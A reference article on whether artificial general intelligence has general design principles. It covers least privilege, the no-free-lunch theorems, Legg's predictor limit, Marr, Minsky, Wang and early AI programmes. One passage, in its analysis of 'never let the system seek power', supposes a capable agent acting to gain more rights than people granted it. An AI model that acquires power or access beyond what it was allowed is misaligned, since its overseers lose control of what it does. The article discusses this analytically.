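# General design principles for artificial general intelligence

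## What counts as a design principle for a general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can learn and carry out a very wide range of tasks, including ones its builders did not foresee. Since the 1950s researchers have proposed general principles for building one. Some principles are about the machine's parts, for example that it needs a memory, and others are about how the whole machine behaves, for example that it should accept correction from the people responsible for it. Researchers disagree about whether any principle holds for every generally intelligent machine, and one that did might be too vague to help choose between designs.

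### General intelligence and agents

According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud first used the term AGI in 1997 for systems that rival or surpass the human brain. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, came up with the term independently in 2001 for a book edited by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin. The book's definition emphasized learning to solve problems that the system did not know about when it was created, which is the sense used here.

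Other definitions compare the machine with people. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines an AGI as a system that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser, 2026) points out that a system can have either quality without the other. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow, while the first large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word of a text, were general but barely articulate.

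Whether AGI already exists depends on how it is defined. In September 2026, Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither gave a definition or a test, and no generally accepted test exists. So anyone who claims that a principle holds for "every AGI" first has to say which machines count.

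Most proposed principles concern agents. An agent is anything that senses its surroundings and keeps acting on them to further some aim. *What Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Waser, 2008) quotes Stan Franklin, who designed an influential model of the mind, as saying that every agent needs sensors, effectors (the means of acting) and drives. A thermostat is about the simplest example. Its goal is a room at 20 degrees. Its policy, the rule for choosing actions based on its observations and goal, is to switch the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21. Its architecture, meaning its parts and how they connect, is a thermometer wired to a switch. Another thermostat could follow the same policy using a microchip, so an agent's policy doesn't determine its architecture.

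Researchers also disagree about what to copy from human intelligence, the one example they all accept. Wang's online introduction to the field, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), sorts their definitions by what they focus on.

| Focus | What the builder tries to reproduce | An example | The difficulty, according to Wang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | The brain, as faithfully as possible | Hierarchical Temporal Memory, software that imitates a layer of the brain's cortex | Some biological detail may be impossible or unnecessary to copy |
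| Behaviour | The way people act and talk | The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation | Some psychological and social detail may be impossible or unnecessary to copy |
| Capability | Solutions to hard practical problems | AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go | No single problem defines intelligence, and special-purpose solutions lack generality |
| Function | A set of abilities such as learning, reasoning and planning | Soar, an architecture for combining such abilities | Existing techniques are fragmented and work together badly |
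| Principle | Rational or optimal conduct | AIXI, a mathematical ideal agent that no computer can run | One theory may not cover everything that intelligence involves |

In the last row, "principle" means a principle that defines intelligence, not advice to a builder, though such a definition can lead to advice. Wang's own definition, in *Objective and Path*, is the ability to adapt to the environment "while working with insufficient knowledge and resources". It leads to the design advice that a system should run on finite hardware, respond in real time, accept unexpected tasks and learn from experience. A builder who wants to copy the brain or win at Go has no particular reason to follow that advice.

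Wang thinks the five objectives differ so deeply that the best way to reach one is usually a poor way to reach the others. If Wang is right, many principles will each hold for only one kind of machine. Waser disagrees, comparing researchers who stick to one objective to the blind men who each know one side of an elephant. Waser would pick a single definition and draw clues from the rest. Waser's evidence is that some projects have drifted from imitating behaviour towards studying the architecture of the mind. That shows that some researchers have changed their objective, but it doesn't show that one design could serve all five.

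### Principles, laws, requirements and goals

The engineering paper *Design Principles* (Fu, Yang and Wood, 2016) reviewed 66 publications and defined a design principle as a fundamental rule, drawn from extensive experience or evidence, that guides designers and increases their chance of success. There is no agreed set of finished AGI systems to draw on, so this report defines a design principle more loosely, as a general statement about a class of systems that gives a builder reason to prefer some designs over others. Whether evidence supports the principle is a separate question, as it often is in ordinary engineering, where most of the publications reviewed did nothing to validate their principles.

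Computer security offers an example of a design principle that works. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for protecting data on shared computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One of them, the principle of least privilege, is that every program and user should have only the access rights that the job requires. A printing program needs to read the document and reach the printer, but it doesn't need to delete other people's files, so it should not have the right to. This limits the damage if an intruder takes over the program.

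Smith (2012) found that five of the eight principles were thriving, including least privilege. Least privilege is the reasoning behind the sudo command on Unix and User Account Control on Windows, which give a user administrator rights for one task instead of all the time. The security community had ignored or abandoned the other three, including economy of mechanism, the advice to keep designs simple. Smith sees no real market for simplicity, because companies earn revenue by selling improvements, and each one adds complexity. Neglect alone is therefore poor evidence that a principle is false.

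*The Anatomy of a Design Principle* (Gregor, Chandra Kruse and Seidel, 2020) offers a template for stating design principles. Roughly, a principle should give an aim, the people it serves, the context, a mechanism, and the reason for using that mechanism. The principle of least privilege includes all five. It limits the damage from errors and break-ins for the owners of a computer that runs many programs by granting each program only the rights it needs, because a program cannot misuse a right it lacks. Many principles for AGI omit two or three of these parts.

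Scientific laws are one of several kinds of statement that look like design principles. A law describes what happens regardless of what anyone wants, and a solid counterexample casts doubt on it. Fu and colleagues quote one group of researchers who say design principles are "not as readily falsifiable as scientific laws" because designers have to interpret them. On this view, a principle fails more slowly than a law. Designers who find it unhelpful argue over it, alter it and eventually drop it.

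A requirement sets a result for one project, such as that this robot must stop within half a second of the operator pressing the button. It doesn't specify how to achieve that result, and it doesn't carry over to other robots. A rule of thumb gives instructions based on intuition or craft knowledge, and aims for a result that is good enough. Fu and colleagues give the example that a bolt should have at least one and a half turns in the threads. They find that rules of thumb tend to be prescriptive, while principles tend to be descriptive. A builder can follow the bolt rule immediately, but usually has to work out how to apply a principle.

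A design principle also differs from a goal that the system itself pursues, though the two are easy to confuse in AI. Suppose engineers want a machine that people can always switch off. They can put the power switch where the machine cannot reach it, or they can train the machine to have the goal of stopping when asked. In the first case the engineers follow a design-time principle, which guides people while they build and which the machine need not represent. In the second the machine has a goal, and the engineers have to worry about whether it learned the one they meant. Least privilege is a design-time principle, and the printing program complies with it without representing it.

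### Parts, wholes and emergence

A component-level principle is about which parts a system has and how they connect, such as "keep short-term memory separate from long-term memory". A system-level principle is about what the whole system does in its environment, whatever its parts, such as "the system should let its operators switch it off".

Principles for a whole system can still shape the design of its parts. Arbital's *Principles in AI alignment*, a page from an online reference work on making AI systems safe to run, reserves the word "principle" for something people want of the whole AI that has already informed narrower proposals for particular parts. It asks contributors not to use the word until an idea has informed more than one specific design proposal and more than one person thinks it is a good idea. Meeting these conditions is only weak evidence that an idea is sound, but they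 exclude wishes that have never influenced a design.

A word such as "memory" can name either a part of a system or an ability it has. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind list ten faculties that they expect a general intelligence to need, including perception, attention, memory and reasoning. They use the list to describe what a system can accomplish, and deliberately leave open how it does so. A machine might remember well without any component that an engineer would label "memory".

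It is also difficult to decide where the whole system ends. Present-day AI models run inside a harness, the surrounding software that supplies instructions, tools and stored information. Burnell and colleagues recommend evaluating the system as a whole. They accept the awkward consequence that a model then seems to gain intelligence when someone improves its harness, much as if a person became cleverer by picking up a calculator. The AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system explores unfamiliar environments and works out the goals for itself. The same model scored 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. A principle about "the system" could therefore hold for only one of these setups.

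Writers on AGI often call the behaviour of a whole system "emergent", in one of two senses. In the first, emergent behaviour is behaviour that nobody programmed directly and that arises from parts interacting with one another and with the environment. For example, Musser's article reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that language models were already general because they could do things beyond their direct training. In the second, a property is emergent if it exists only in the whole. A car's stopping distance is emergent in this sense because it depends on the brakes, the tyres, the weight and the road together, yet engineers plan it in advance. The difference matters to builders, who may discover an unprogrammed behaviour only by running the machine. Waser's classification, which treats behaviour and capability as emergent properties and the rest of Wang's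 list as levels of architecture, fits the second sense better. The sections that follow use "emergent" in the first sense.

### Scope, content and checkability

Three questions help in judging a proposed principle. They are this reference's working tests, and no standards body has adopted them.

- Scope is the range of systems for which the principle holds.
- Content is the set of designs that the principle rules out.
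- Checkability is whether a builder can tell if a given design follows the principle.

Systems engineering, the discipline of building large and complicated systems, offers a partial precedent for deciding what counts as a principle. *Systems Engineering Principles*, an article in the field's online handbook, SEBoK, lists seven criteria for a valid principle. It should apply across types of system, contexts and project phases, be supported by literature or widely accepted, and not be a "how to" statement. These criteria are mostly about how broadly a principle applies. None requires it to rule anything out, and a statement as vague as "build it well" would meet several of them.

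Least privilege does well on all three tests. It holds for any system that grants rights to programs or users. It rules out the common, convenient design in which every program runs with full rights. A builder can check it by listing each program's rights, removing one and seeing whether the program still works, although deciding what a complicated job needs can take a lot of effort. Four typical statements about AGI do worse.

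| Statement | Scope | Content | Checkability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the system a memory | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| A good controller models what it controls | Passes if "models" has a loose meaning | Passes if "models" has a strict meaning | Fails as worded |
| Understand your system | Passes | Passes weakly | Fails |
| Never let the system seek power | Fails if taken literally | Passes | Fails |

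"Give the system a memory" applies to any machine that has to learn, and a builder can easily check for a memory, but every computer has one. Hendrycks and colleagues separate three abilities that the word covers: holding information in mind while using it, storing new information for the long term, and retrieving what is stored. They gave GPT-5, a 2025 model, four out of ten for the first, zero for the second and four for the third. The instruction to include a memory gives a builder no reason to prefer a design that would have raised the second score. A principle that would is "The system should still be able to use on Friday what someone taught it on Monday", which a builder could test in a week.

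The good regulator theorem, a result from cybernetics (the study of control and feedback), is informally stated as "a good controller models what it controls." On a loose reading, a controller models a thing if its actions correspond to the thing's states in some regular way. A thermostat then models the room, and nearly every other working controller also models what it controls, so this reading rules out almost no designs. On a strict reading, the controller must contain a world model, which is information that predicts how its environment will respond to its actions. This rules out many designs, including the thermostat, even though it keeps a room at 20 degrees without predicting anything. A builder therefore has to choose a reading before checking a design against the statement.

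"Understand your system" resembles Arbital's understandability principle, which holds that builders are safer the more they understand of what goes on inside their AI. It applies to anything people build. It does favour the more transparent of two otherwise equal designs, but real designs are rarely otherwise equal, and it gives no guidance on how much performance to trade for transparency or how much understanding is enough. Watson (2018), in *Engineering Elegant Systems*, a NASA presentation, separates principles that guide the engineering of a system from principles that define the system's characteristics. "Understand your system" is of the first kind, so checking whether it has been followed would require examining the engineers as well as the machine.

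"Never let the system seek power" is a substantive rule, but as worded it does not hold for many useful agents. If power includes money, access and influence, the rule forbids an assistant from asking for a credit card to book a flight, and few people who state the rule mean that. The rule is even harder to check, because "never" includes situations that testing leaves out. A builder can watch a system behave modestly in a thousand trials and learn little about those situations. Least privilege addresses part of the same worry by limiting the rights that people grant, which they can list. It does not address what a capable agent might do to gain more rights.

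## Whether intelligence has general principles at all

A principle useful for building every AGI would have to describe something all AGIs have in common. The argument for expecting a common feature is that tasks in our world share structure, and any system that does well on a wide range of them must exploit that structure. Successful systems would therefore resemble one another in some respect, and people could describe the resemblance briefly enough to build from it. This argument would fail if tasks had too little in common, if systems exploited the shared structure by unrelated methods, or if the resemblance were too complicated to write down.

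### Shared structure and the no-free-lunch theorems

The best-known objection to the claim about tasks comes from the no-free-lunch theorems of the 1990s. In a small example of the main idea, a predictor sees the first two bits of a three-bit string and guesses the third, using any fixed rule. There are eight such strings.

| String | "Repeat the second bit" | "Reverse the second bit" | "Always say 0" |
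|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 001 | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| 010 | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 011 | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| 100 | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 101 | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| 110 | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 111 | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Total right | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Every other rule also scores exactly four. Each of the four possible openings belongs to two strings, one ending in 0 and one ending in 1. A rule gives one answer per opening, so it is right for only one of the two strings.

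The same counting argument applies to larger problems. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, imagine an unknown function that turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. A learner sees that it turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these three observations, and they divide evenly among the 19 possible outputs for 0. Most people would guess that the function turns 0 into 0, but a cubic formula that also fits the observations turns 0 into 9. A learner that generalises must therefore prefer some functions to others before it sees the data, a preference researchers call an inductive bias.

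A learner cannot get its first bias from experience, because using past problems to choose a bias is itself a prediction problem, and the same counting argument applies to it. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a toy version of evolution. Each creature is born with a fixed function, faces one number a day, and dies if it gives the wrong answer. After three days, every survivor has a perfect record, but if the original population contained all possible functions in equal numbers, the survivors do no better than chance on day four.

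The usual reply is that our world is not a uniform draw from all possible worlds. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, point out that giving every possibility equal weight is itself a strong assumption, which amounts to assuming that nobody can learn anything from any number of examples. For optimisation, the search for the best of many options, Igel and Toussaint explain in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that the result holds for equally likely problems exactly when shuffling the scores among the options leaves the set of problems unchanged. A set of realistic landscapes fails this condition, because shuffling the heights on a map of hills turns the landscape into noise. They think most problem sets of practical interest fail it too.

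There is also direct evidence that real data are unusual. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that outputs them, so regular data have low complexity. Nearly all possible data have almost no regularity. Of all the bit strings of a given length, at most about one in a million has a program at least 21 bits shorter than the string. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) used trained neural networks to compress the correct answers in collections of images and tables. The answers shrank so much that they could not plausibly have been drawn uniformly at random.

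Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, accepts that real problems may be far from uniformly distributed, and treats the uniform case as a mathematical tool. An algorithm does well when it suits the problems it is given, and knowing that those problems are not uniformly distributed doesn't reveal which algorithm suits them. Cross-validation, for example, tests several methods on data held back from training and chooses the best. Averaged over all possible problems, choosing the worst would work equally well. Hardly any scientist would do that, but justifying the usual choice requires an assumption about the world that, according to Wolpert, nobody has formalised.

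Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend a weaker lesson, that for every method that learns from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and another such method does well. They add that many standard methods also take in a set of assumptions chosen for the problem, and do as well as those assumptions allow. A general principle could likewise specify the method and leave the assumptions to be chosen using knowledge of the particular problem.

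The theorems therefore limit the scope of general principles but do not rule them out. No principle of learning can hold for every logically possible task, so a principle for AGI has to rely on regularities in the tasks the machine will actually face. Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that generality exists only relative to a stated range of tasks, and that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can destroy it.

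### What successful systems share

Networks built for one kind of data often work on others. Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables about airline delays and online clicks into images and gave them to convolutional networks, which were designed for photographs. The tables had no spatial layout, yet the networks found patterns that carried over to new cases. The researchers attribute this to a general bias toward simple patterns. They also found that GPT-3, a 2020 language model, was far more likely to generate simple number sequences than complicated ones, and that its larger versions had a stronger bias. Untrained networks with random settings had the bias too, so training data cannot be its only source.

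Separate designs for images and language have also been converging on the transformer, the network design behind current language models. This is weaker evidence of a common principle than it looks, because engineers copy designs that work. Ebtekar and colleagues consider it an open question how much of the transformer is a historical accident and how much follows from the task of predicting language.

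One design may also need much more computation or data than another for the same task. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) describes formal results in which some kinds of structure impose computation or data requirements that a bigger model alone does not remove. The structure has to come from the design, the representation of the data or the training examples. Building it in explicitly can give the same performance with far fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Two systems could therefore exploit the same structure at very different computing costs.

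Even if every successful learner prefers simple explanations, that may tell a builder very little, because the length of an explanation depends on the language it is written in. Ebtekar and colleagues note that any preference is a preference for simplicity in some language. They instead call an explanation simple if a short program can produce it using the information the learner already has. They analyse a version of Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives shorter programs more weight. Another method can do substantially better only if its code already contains information about the answers.

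No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, although Ebtekar and colleagues cite evidence that leading AI systems roughly approximate it. *On the Principles of Parsimony and Self-Consistency for the Emergence of Intelligence* (2022) argues that scientific principles of intelligence should be measurable with finite observations and lead to systems that run on limited resources, a standard that Solomonoff induction fails. By the three tests, "prefer simple explanations" has wide scope, but it gains content only when a builder decides how to measure simplicity and how much computing to use to find it.

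### Problems with and without a clean theory

Successful systems could share a great deal and still have no short description. David Marr, who studied vision at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explained how this might happen in *Artificial Intelligence: A Personal View* (1977). For some problems, a theory can state what to compute and why without saying how. Marr called this a Type 1 theory, and once someone has found one, nobody has to find it again. The Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves of different frequencies, has such a theory. Its definition doesn't depend on how it is calculated, so a computer program and an optical device can both carry it out. Horn's method for working out an object's shape from the shading in a picture is another example.

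Other problems have only a Type 2 theory, because many processes act at the same time and their "interaction is its own simplest description". Marr's best candidate was predicting how a protein folds. A large number of influences act on a long chain of amino acids as it moves. Only a few are important at any moment, but those few are decisive, and most of the influences matter at some stage, so a theory that leaves most of them out will fail. Marr suspected that separating a figure from its background is a problem of this kind, and that English grammar might be another. Its rules may be useful conventions for putting thoughts into a sequence of words, with no deep principle behind them.

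The two types are the ends of a spectrum, and a researcher can rarely be sure where a problem lies on it. Failing to find a clean theory doesn't prove that none exists. A large program that works may even contain one, obscured by what Marr called a "mound of small administrative decisions". Researchers can also accept a theory that is too clean. Julesz proposed that people can tell two textures apart only if certain simple statistics of their brightness differ. He then found textures that people could not tell apart even though these statistics differed. Marr's own explanation used a messier collection of grouping processes.

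Marr expected evolution to have added separate modules for motion, colour and depth as animals needed them, with no single theory behind them all. Even if he was right, a builder needs only principles for making the machine, and these may exist without principles that explain the finished product. Variation and selection are simple to describe, and they produced the untidy modules. Likewise, a learning method might be easy to state even if nobody could summarise what a machine becomes after using it.

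### Many principles, a few or one

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, held that intelligence has no central principle. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), he described a mind as a large collection of "agents", simple processes that cannot think on their own. *Where to find the mind* (2010) gives the example of an agent called More, which judges whether there is more of something. More is itself a society of agents that compare different sorts of amounts, and those agents consist of others. *The SP theory of intelligence* (2015) quotes Minsky's summary, "The trick is that there is no trick." He thought the power of intelligence comes from its diversity.

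*The SP theory of intelligence* accepts that the mind is in many respects a kluge, a clumsy solution that works. But it argues that a collection of unrelated programs is unlikely to combine different kinds of knowledge as smoothly as people do, so intelligence may still have general principles. Minsky's view of the mind as a society is also very broad. *Mindstorms in Natural Language-Based Societies of Mind* (2023), which builds groups of neural networks that communicate mainly in ordinary language, says that any standard neural network could in principle count as a society of mind, with its simple neurons as the members. If so, "build a society" excludes very few designs unless someone also specifies how the members should differ.

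Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, hypothesize instead that a few principles, rather than "an encyclopedic list of heuristics", could explain both human and animal intelligence. They compare this with physics, where predicting a complex system takes a great deal of calculation even when the laws are known. On this view, the untidiness that impressed Minsky is compatible with a short list of principles.

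Their principles are inductive biases. They list seven that neural networks already use, including convolution, which lets a network treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears in a picture. They propose six more, such as the assumption that a change in the world usually has a small and local cause. Thirteen is already more than most people mean by "a few", and they don't claim that either list is complete. The difference between this hypothesis and Minsky's emphasis on diversity is therefore partly about how many principles there are.

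Goyal and Bengio also argued in 2020 that more data and computing power would not be enough without additional biases. Machine vision has since given that claim only limited support. Convolutional networks have largely given way to designs with less built-in structure, as Ebtekar and colleagues note, in line with the "bitter lesson" that general methods backed by more computing tend to win. Goyal and Bengio's own description of a built-in bias as "training data in disguise" could explain this, since the advantage of such a bias may shrink as real data accumulate. Their biases would then be most useful where examples are scarce, and poor candidates for things every intelligent system must have.

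Wang's definition of intelligence, as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, amounts to a single principle. *Objective and Path* lists simplicity, elegance and consistency among the advantages of defining intelligence by a principle. It also explains what this principle excludes by sorting reasoning systems according to the knowledge and computing resources they are assumed to have. A "pure-axiomatic" system has all that its problems require, a "semi-axiomatic" system has enough only in some respects, and a "non-axiomatic" system, the kind Wang wants, must work with too little of both in every respect.

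Wang's principle applies to every physical machine, since all of them have limited time and memory, and it rules out designs that work only with complete information. It is less helpful for choosing among the remaining designs. *An Axiomatic Approach to General Intelligence* (Kwon and Paeng, 2026) also starts from finite capacity, but adds axioms to explain how a system forms its basic units of representation, which Kwon and Paeng think Wang's account leaves out.

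Wang and Minsky could both be right, because Wang describes the conditions under which an intelligent system works and Minsky describes its machinery. A machine short of time and knowledge may well need many different methods. The harder question for a builder is whether anything useful can be said about which methods suit those conditions. Goyal and Bengio try to answer it with their list.

### Legg's limit on elegant predictors

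Shane Legg proved a theorem in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that seems to count against short principles. It concerns programs that read a sequence of bits and predict the next one, with unlimited time, memory and data. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that generates it, and the complexity of a predictor is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions.

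The proof begins by turning a predictor against itself. Take any predictor, run it, and write down the opposite of each prediction. The result is a sequence on which the predictor is wrong every time. The program that generates this sequence is only slightly longer than the predictor, because it consists of the predictor and an instruction to reverse the output. So every simple predictor fails on some simple sequence. It follows that if a predictor *p* can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n*, then

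K(*p*) ≥ *n* − *c*,

where K(*p*) is the predictor's complexity and *c* is a constant that doesn't depend on *n*. Very powerful predictors must be complex.

Legg also shows that mathematicians cannot prove that a predictor has this power once *n* passes a modest limit. Suppose such a proof existed for some large *n*. A short program could search all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one that works and output the predictor it describes. The program would need only a fixed amount of code plus roughly log₂ *n* bits to specify *n*, so it would be a short description of a predictor that, by the previous result, has no short description. For a reasonable choice of formal system, Legg puts the limit at an *n* of about 1,000 bits, which is as much information as 125 characters of plain text.

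The theorem rules out a short, computable program that learns every sequence up to a high level of complexity, so no principle can specify one. But this result depends heavily on the requirement that the program learn *every* such sequence. A predictor that always outputs 0 can learn an extremely complex sequence if that sequence eventually becomes all zeros.

Legg also proves that one short predictor learns every sequence that some program can generate in fewer than 2*ⁿ* steps for the *n*th bit, beyond some point in the sequence. The sequences that require a complex predictor are practically impossible to compute, so a machine in our world may never meet one. The short predictor is useless in practice, because after 50 bits it would have to run about two quadrillion programs for up to two quadrillion steps each. Limited computing time is therefore a more serious obstacle to learning in our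 world than the length of the program.

A short design principle can hold for a complex learner, as long as it leaves most of the design open. Similarly, the principle of least privilege fits in one sentence and applies to operating systems that are far too large for anyone to summarise. The limit on proof affects how well we can check a principle more than how widely it applies. Legg concludes that the development of very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental, so builders will have to test the result to know whether a principle has worked.

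### Inferring principles from one example

Anyone looking for general principles of intelligence has very few generally intelligent systems to study. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) says that "N equals 1" because humans are the only available instance. Bakshi's taxonomy is a good test of how much someone can learn from humans alone. It draws on AI research, anthropology, law and economics, and reduces 30 candidate requirements to 23 "constraints" in eight clusters, each of which has to meet four criteria. The constraints include causal reasoning, curiosity, embodiment, cultural transmission and symbol grounding, which is the connection between a system's symbols and the things they stand for.

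| Criterion | What it requires | What a single example can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Any general intelligence needs the property, not only people | Very little, because the best test is a system that lacks it |
| Independence | The property doesn't follow from another constraint | Something, if the two properties can come apart in people |
| Level specificity | No other constraint covers the same level of description | Little, because it depends mostly on how the author divides up the levels |
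| Evidential support | At least two independent research traditions support it | Whether the traditions agree about people |

The necessity criterion is meant to separate what any general intelligence requires from what people merely happen to have. Bakshi keeps a constraint if a system without it would fall short "across some non-trivial class of domains". Read literally, that would make eyesight a requirement, since a blind person cannot learn to sort paint by colour, yet blind people are generally intelligent. A stricter reading would need some way to tell gaps that rule out general intelligence from gaps that don't, and the human example alone doesn't provide one.

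Requiring support from two independent traditions is a weaker test of whether a principle is general than it seems. Anthropologists, lawyers and economists use different methods, but they all study humans. Their agreement that people learn from one another's culture is good evidence about people, but little evidence about a machine that could copy its memories directly into another machine.

Bakshi examines only six constraints in depth, calls the other 17 candidates, and admits that the case for necessity is weaker for embodiment and social intelligence than for causal reasoning and symbol grounding. The paper also makes five predictions that could fail, which is more than most lists of requirements offer. One is that progress in symbol grounding will not carry over to causal reasoning. A correlation above 0.7 between the two, across at least ten families of leading AI models tested within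 a year, would refute it.

A low score on a new version of a test is poor evidence of a lasting structural limit, because scores can rise quickly. Bakshi cites the ARC-AGI puzzles, on which OpenAI's o3 model scored about 87.5% in December 2024. When a harder version came out in 2025, similar models scored about 20% or less, and the best entry in that year's competition reached about 24%. Bakshi reads the drop as a sign that gains on one test don't carry over to the next. But GPT-6 Astra has since come close to a perfect score on a still newer version, ARC-AGI-3, though only with suitable software around the model.

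Kwon and Paeng rely even more directly on a single example, humans. They define general intelligence as whatever people do when they are being intelligent, look for axioms that people appear to satisfy, and report that humans are the only known system to satisfy all of them. Because they chose the axioms to fit people, the fit is no evidence that other intelligent systems must satisfy them. Majumdar questions whether human intelligence is general at all, since human competence reflects the narrow range of tasks that our environment and culture have set.

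Other animals provide some further evidence. Goyal and Bengio mention corvids, the family of birds that includes crows, as surprisingly strong reasoners without language. That counts against any principle that makes language necessary for reasoning. But the evidence is limited because corvids evolved on the same planet as people and have a much narrower range of skills.

Today's AI systems are better candidates for a second example, but whether they count depends on what someone wants to show. They are useful for refuting claims that intelligence requires a particular feature. If a model without a body can learn a wide range of tasks, then learning those tasks doesn't require a body. A defender of embodiment can answer that the model learned from text by people who had bodies. That may be correct, but it supports only the much weaker claim that somebody's bodily experience has to enter the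 training data somehow, which a builder could arrange without building a robot.

AI systems are much less useful for confirming that a feature is universal. If people and language models both organise events into stories, the models may have learned this from human writing. Comparing several models doesn't solve the problem because they share training data and ancestry, as Bakshi warns.

Better evidence comes from networks that have never learned from human data. The untrained networks that Goldblum and colleagues tested already preferred simple sequences. Ebtekar and colleagues describe an experiment by Grau-Moya and colleagues in which a network trained only on the output of randomly generated programs learned to approximate Solomonoff induction on the sequences it was given. People designed these networks, so they are not a fully independent example, but nobody had to deliberately build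 the preference for simple sequences into the untrained ones.

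## Principles proposed since the 1950s and how they fared

Researchers have been testing general principles of intelligence for about seventy years by trying to build machines based on them. The best-known principles were instructions for builders, and most implied a forecast that can now be compared with what happened.

### Requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, published the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). It applies to any regulator, meaning anything that acts to keep an outcome steady despite disturbances. A regulator with few responses cannot fully control a situation with many disturbances, and the law gives the minimum variation that will remain in the outcome.

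Suppose a machine faces 12 possible disturbances and has 3 possible responses. Assume that, for any one response, different disturbances always lead to different outcomes. The machine picks one response to each disturbance, so it must use at least one of its responses for four or more disturbances. Those four disturbances then lead to four different outcomes. However well the machine chooses, at least 12 ÷ 3 = 4 outcomes remain possible. In general,

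number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses.

Ashby's law of requisite variety implies that builders should give a machine more responses or shield it from some disturbances, because better decisions cannot make up for missing responses. The theorem assumes that different disturbances lead to different outcomes when the machine responds in the same way, which is often false. A thermostat has only two responses, yet it copes with open windows, cold nights and crowded rooms, because many different disturbances have the same effect on the temperature. A builder therefore has to know which differences between disturbances matter before counting them. Nobody can do that for an AGI, which has to deal with tasks its builders did not foresee. The law also gives only the number of responses needed, not what they should be. Ashby later tried to say more about the inside of a regulator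 in the good regulator theorem, which he proved with Roger Conant in 1970.

### Symbols and search

In 1956, Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw built the Logic Theorist, a program that proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on logic. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), Newell and Simon drew on such programs to propose two general hypotheses about how intelligent machines work internally.

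A physical symbol system is a machine that stores symbols, combines them into expressions, and runs processes that create and change those expressions. An expression can stand for an object or for a procedure the machine can carry out. The physical symbol system hypothesis is that such a system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Necessary" means that every generally intelligent system, including a person, is a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" means that people could organise any large enough symbol system to be generally intelligent.

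According to the heuristic search hypothesis, such a system solves problems by generating possible solutions as expressions and modifying them step by step until one works. The number of possibilities makes this difficult. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so looking eight moves ahead means considering more than two trillion sequences. An intelligent program needs heuristics, which are rules of thumb that let it skip nearly all of them.

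Builders who accepted both hypotheses would describe a problem in explicit symbols and then focus on finding good heuristics. Newell and Simon were unusually willing to be proved wrong, and presented the hypotheses as empirical claims, like the theory that living things consist of cells. In 1958 they had also forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took nearly forty.

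Symbolic programs did well in logic, algebra and other areas where people could write down the rules, but much worse at vision and understanding everyday language. Later successes in vision and language came from neural networks, which store what they learn as millions or billions of numbers. Whether this refutes the physical symbol system hypothesis depends on how strictly it is read. On a loose reading, every general-purpose digital computer is a physical symbol system. Neural networks run on such computers, so the hypothesis survives, but it no longer rules out any program. On a strict reading, the symbols must stand for things in the problem, and the processes that act on them must do the reasoning. Language models weren't designed that way, and they became far more general than any hand-built symbol system.

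Search has done better. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, still searched through possible continuations of the game. Its heuristics came from neural networks that had learned to evaluate positions rather than from hand-written rules.

### The knowledge principle and Cyc

By the 1970s some researchers thought that Newell and Simon had overemphasized general reasoning. Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford University was building expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow subject. One Stanford program, MYCIN, used several hundred rules to recommend treatment for serious infections. In a blind evaluation published in 1979, specialists judged 65% of its recommendations acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five members of the medical faculty. MYCIN's method of reasoning was simple, so most of its success must have come from its knowledge.

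Douglas Lenat and Feigenbaum turned this into a general claim in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987, expanded in 1991). Their knowledge principle holds that a system performs at a high level mainly because of the specific knowledge it can apply to a subject. But expert systems failed badly outside their own subject. A medical program given a description of a rusty car might diagnose measles. Lenat and Feigenbaum therefore added the breadth hypothesis, which holds that a system facing something unexpected needs more general knowledge, or analogies with distant subjects, to fall back on.

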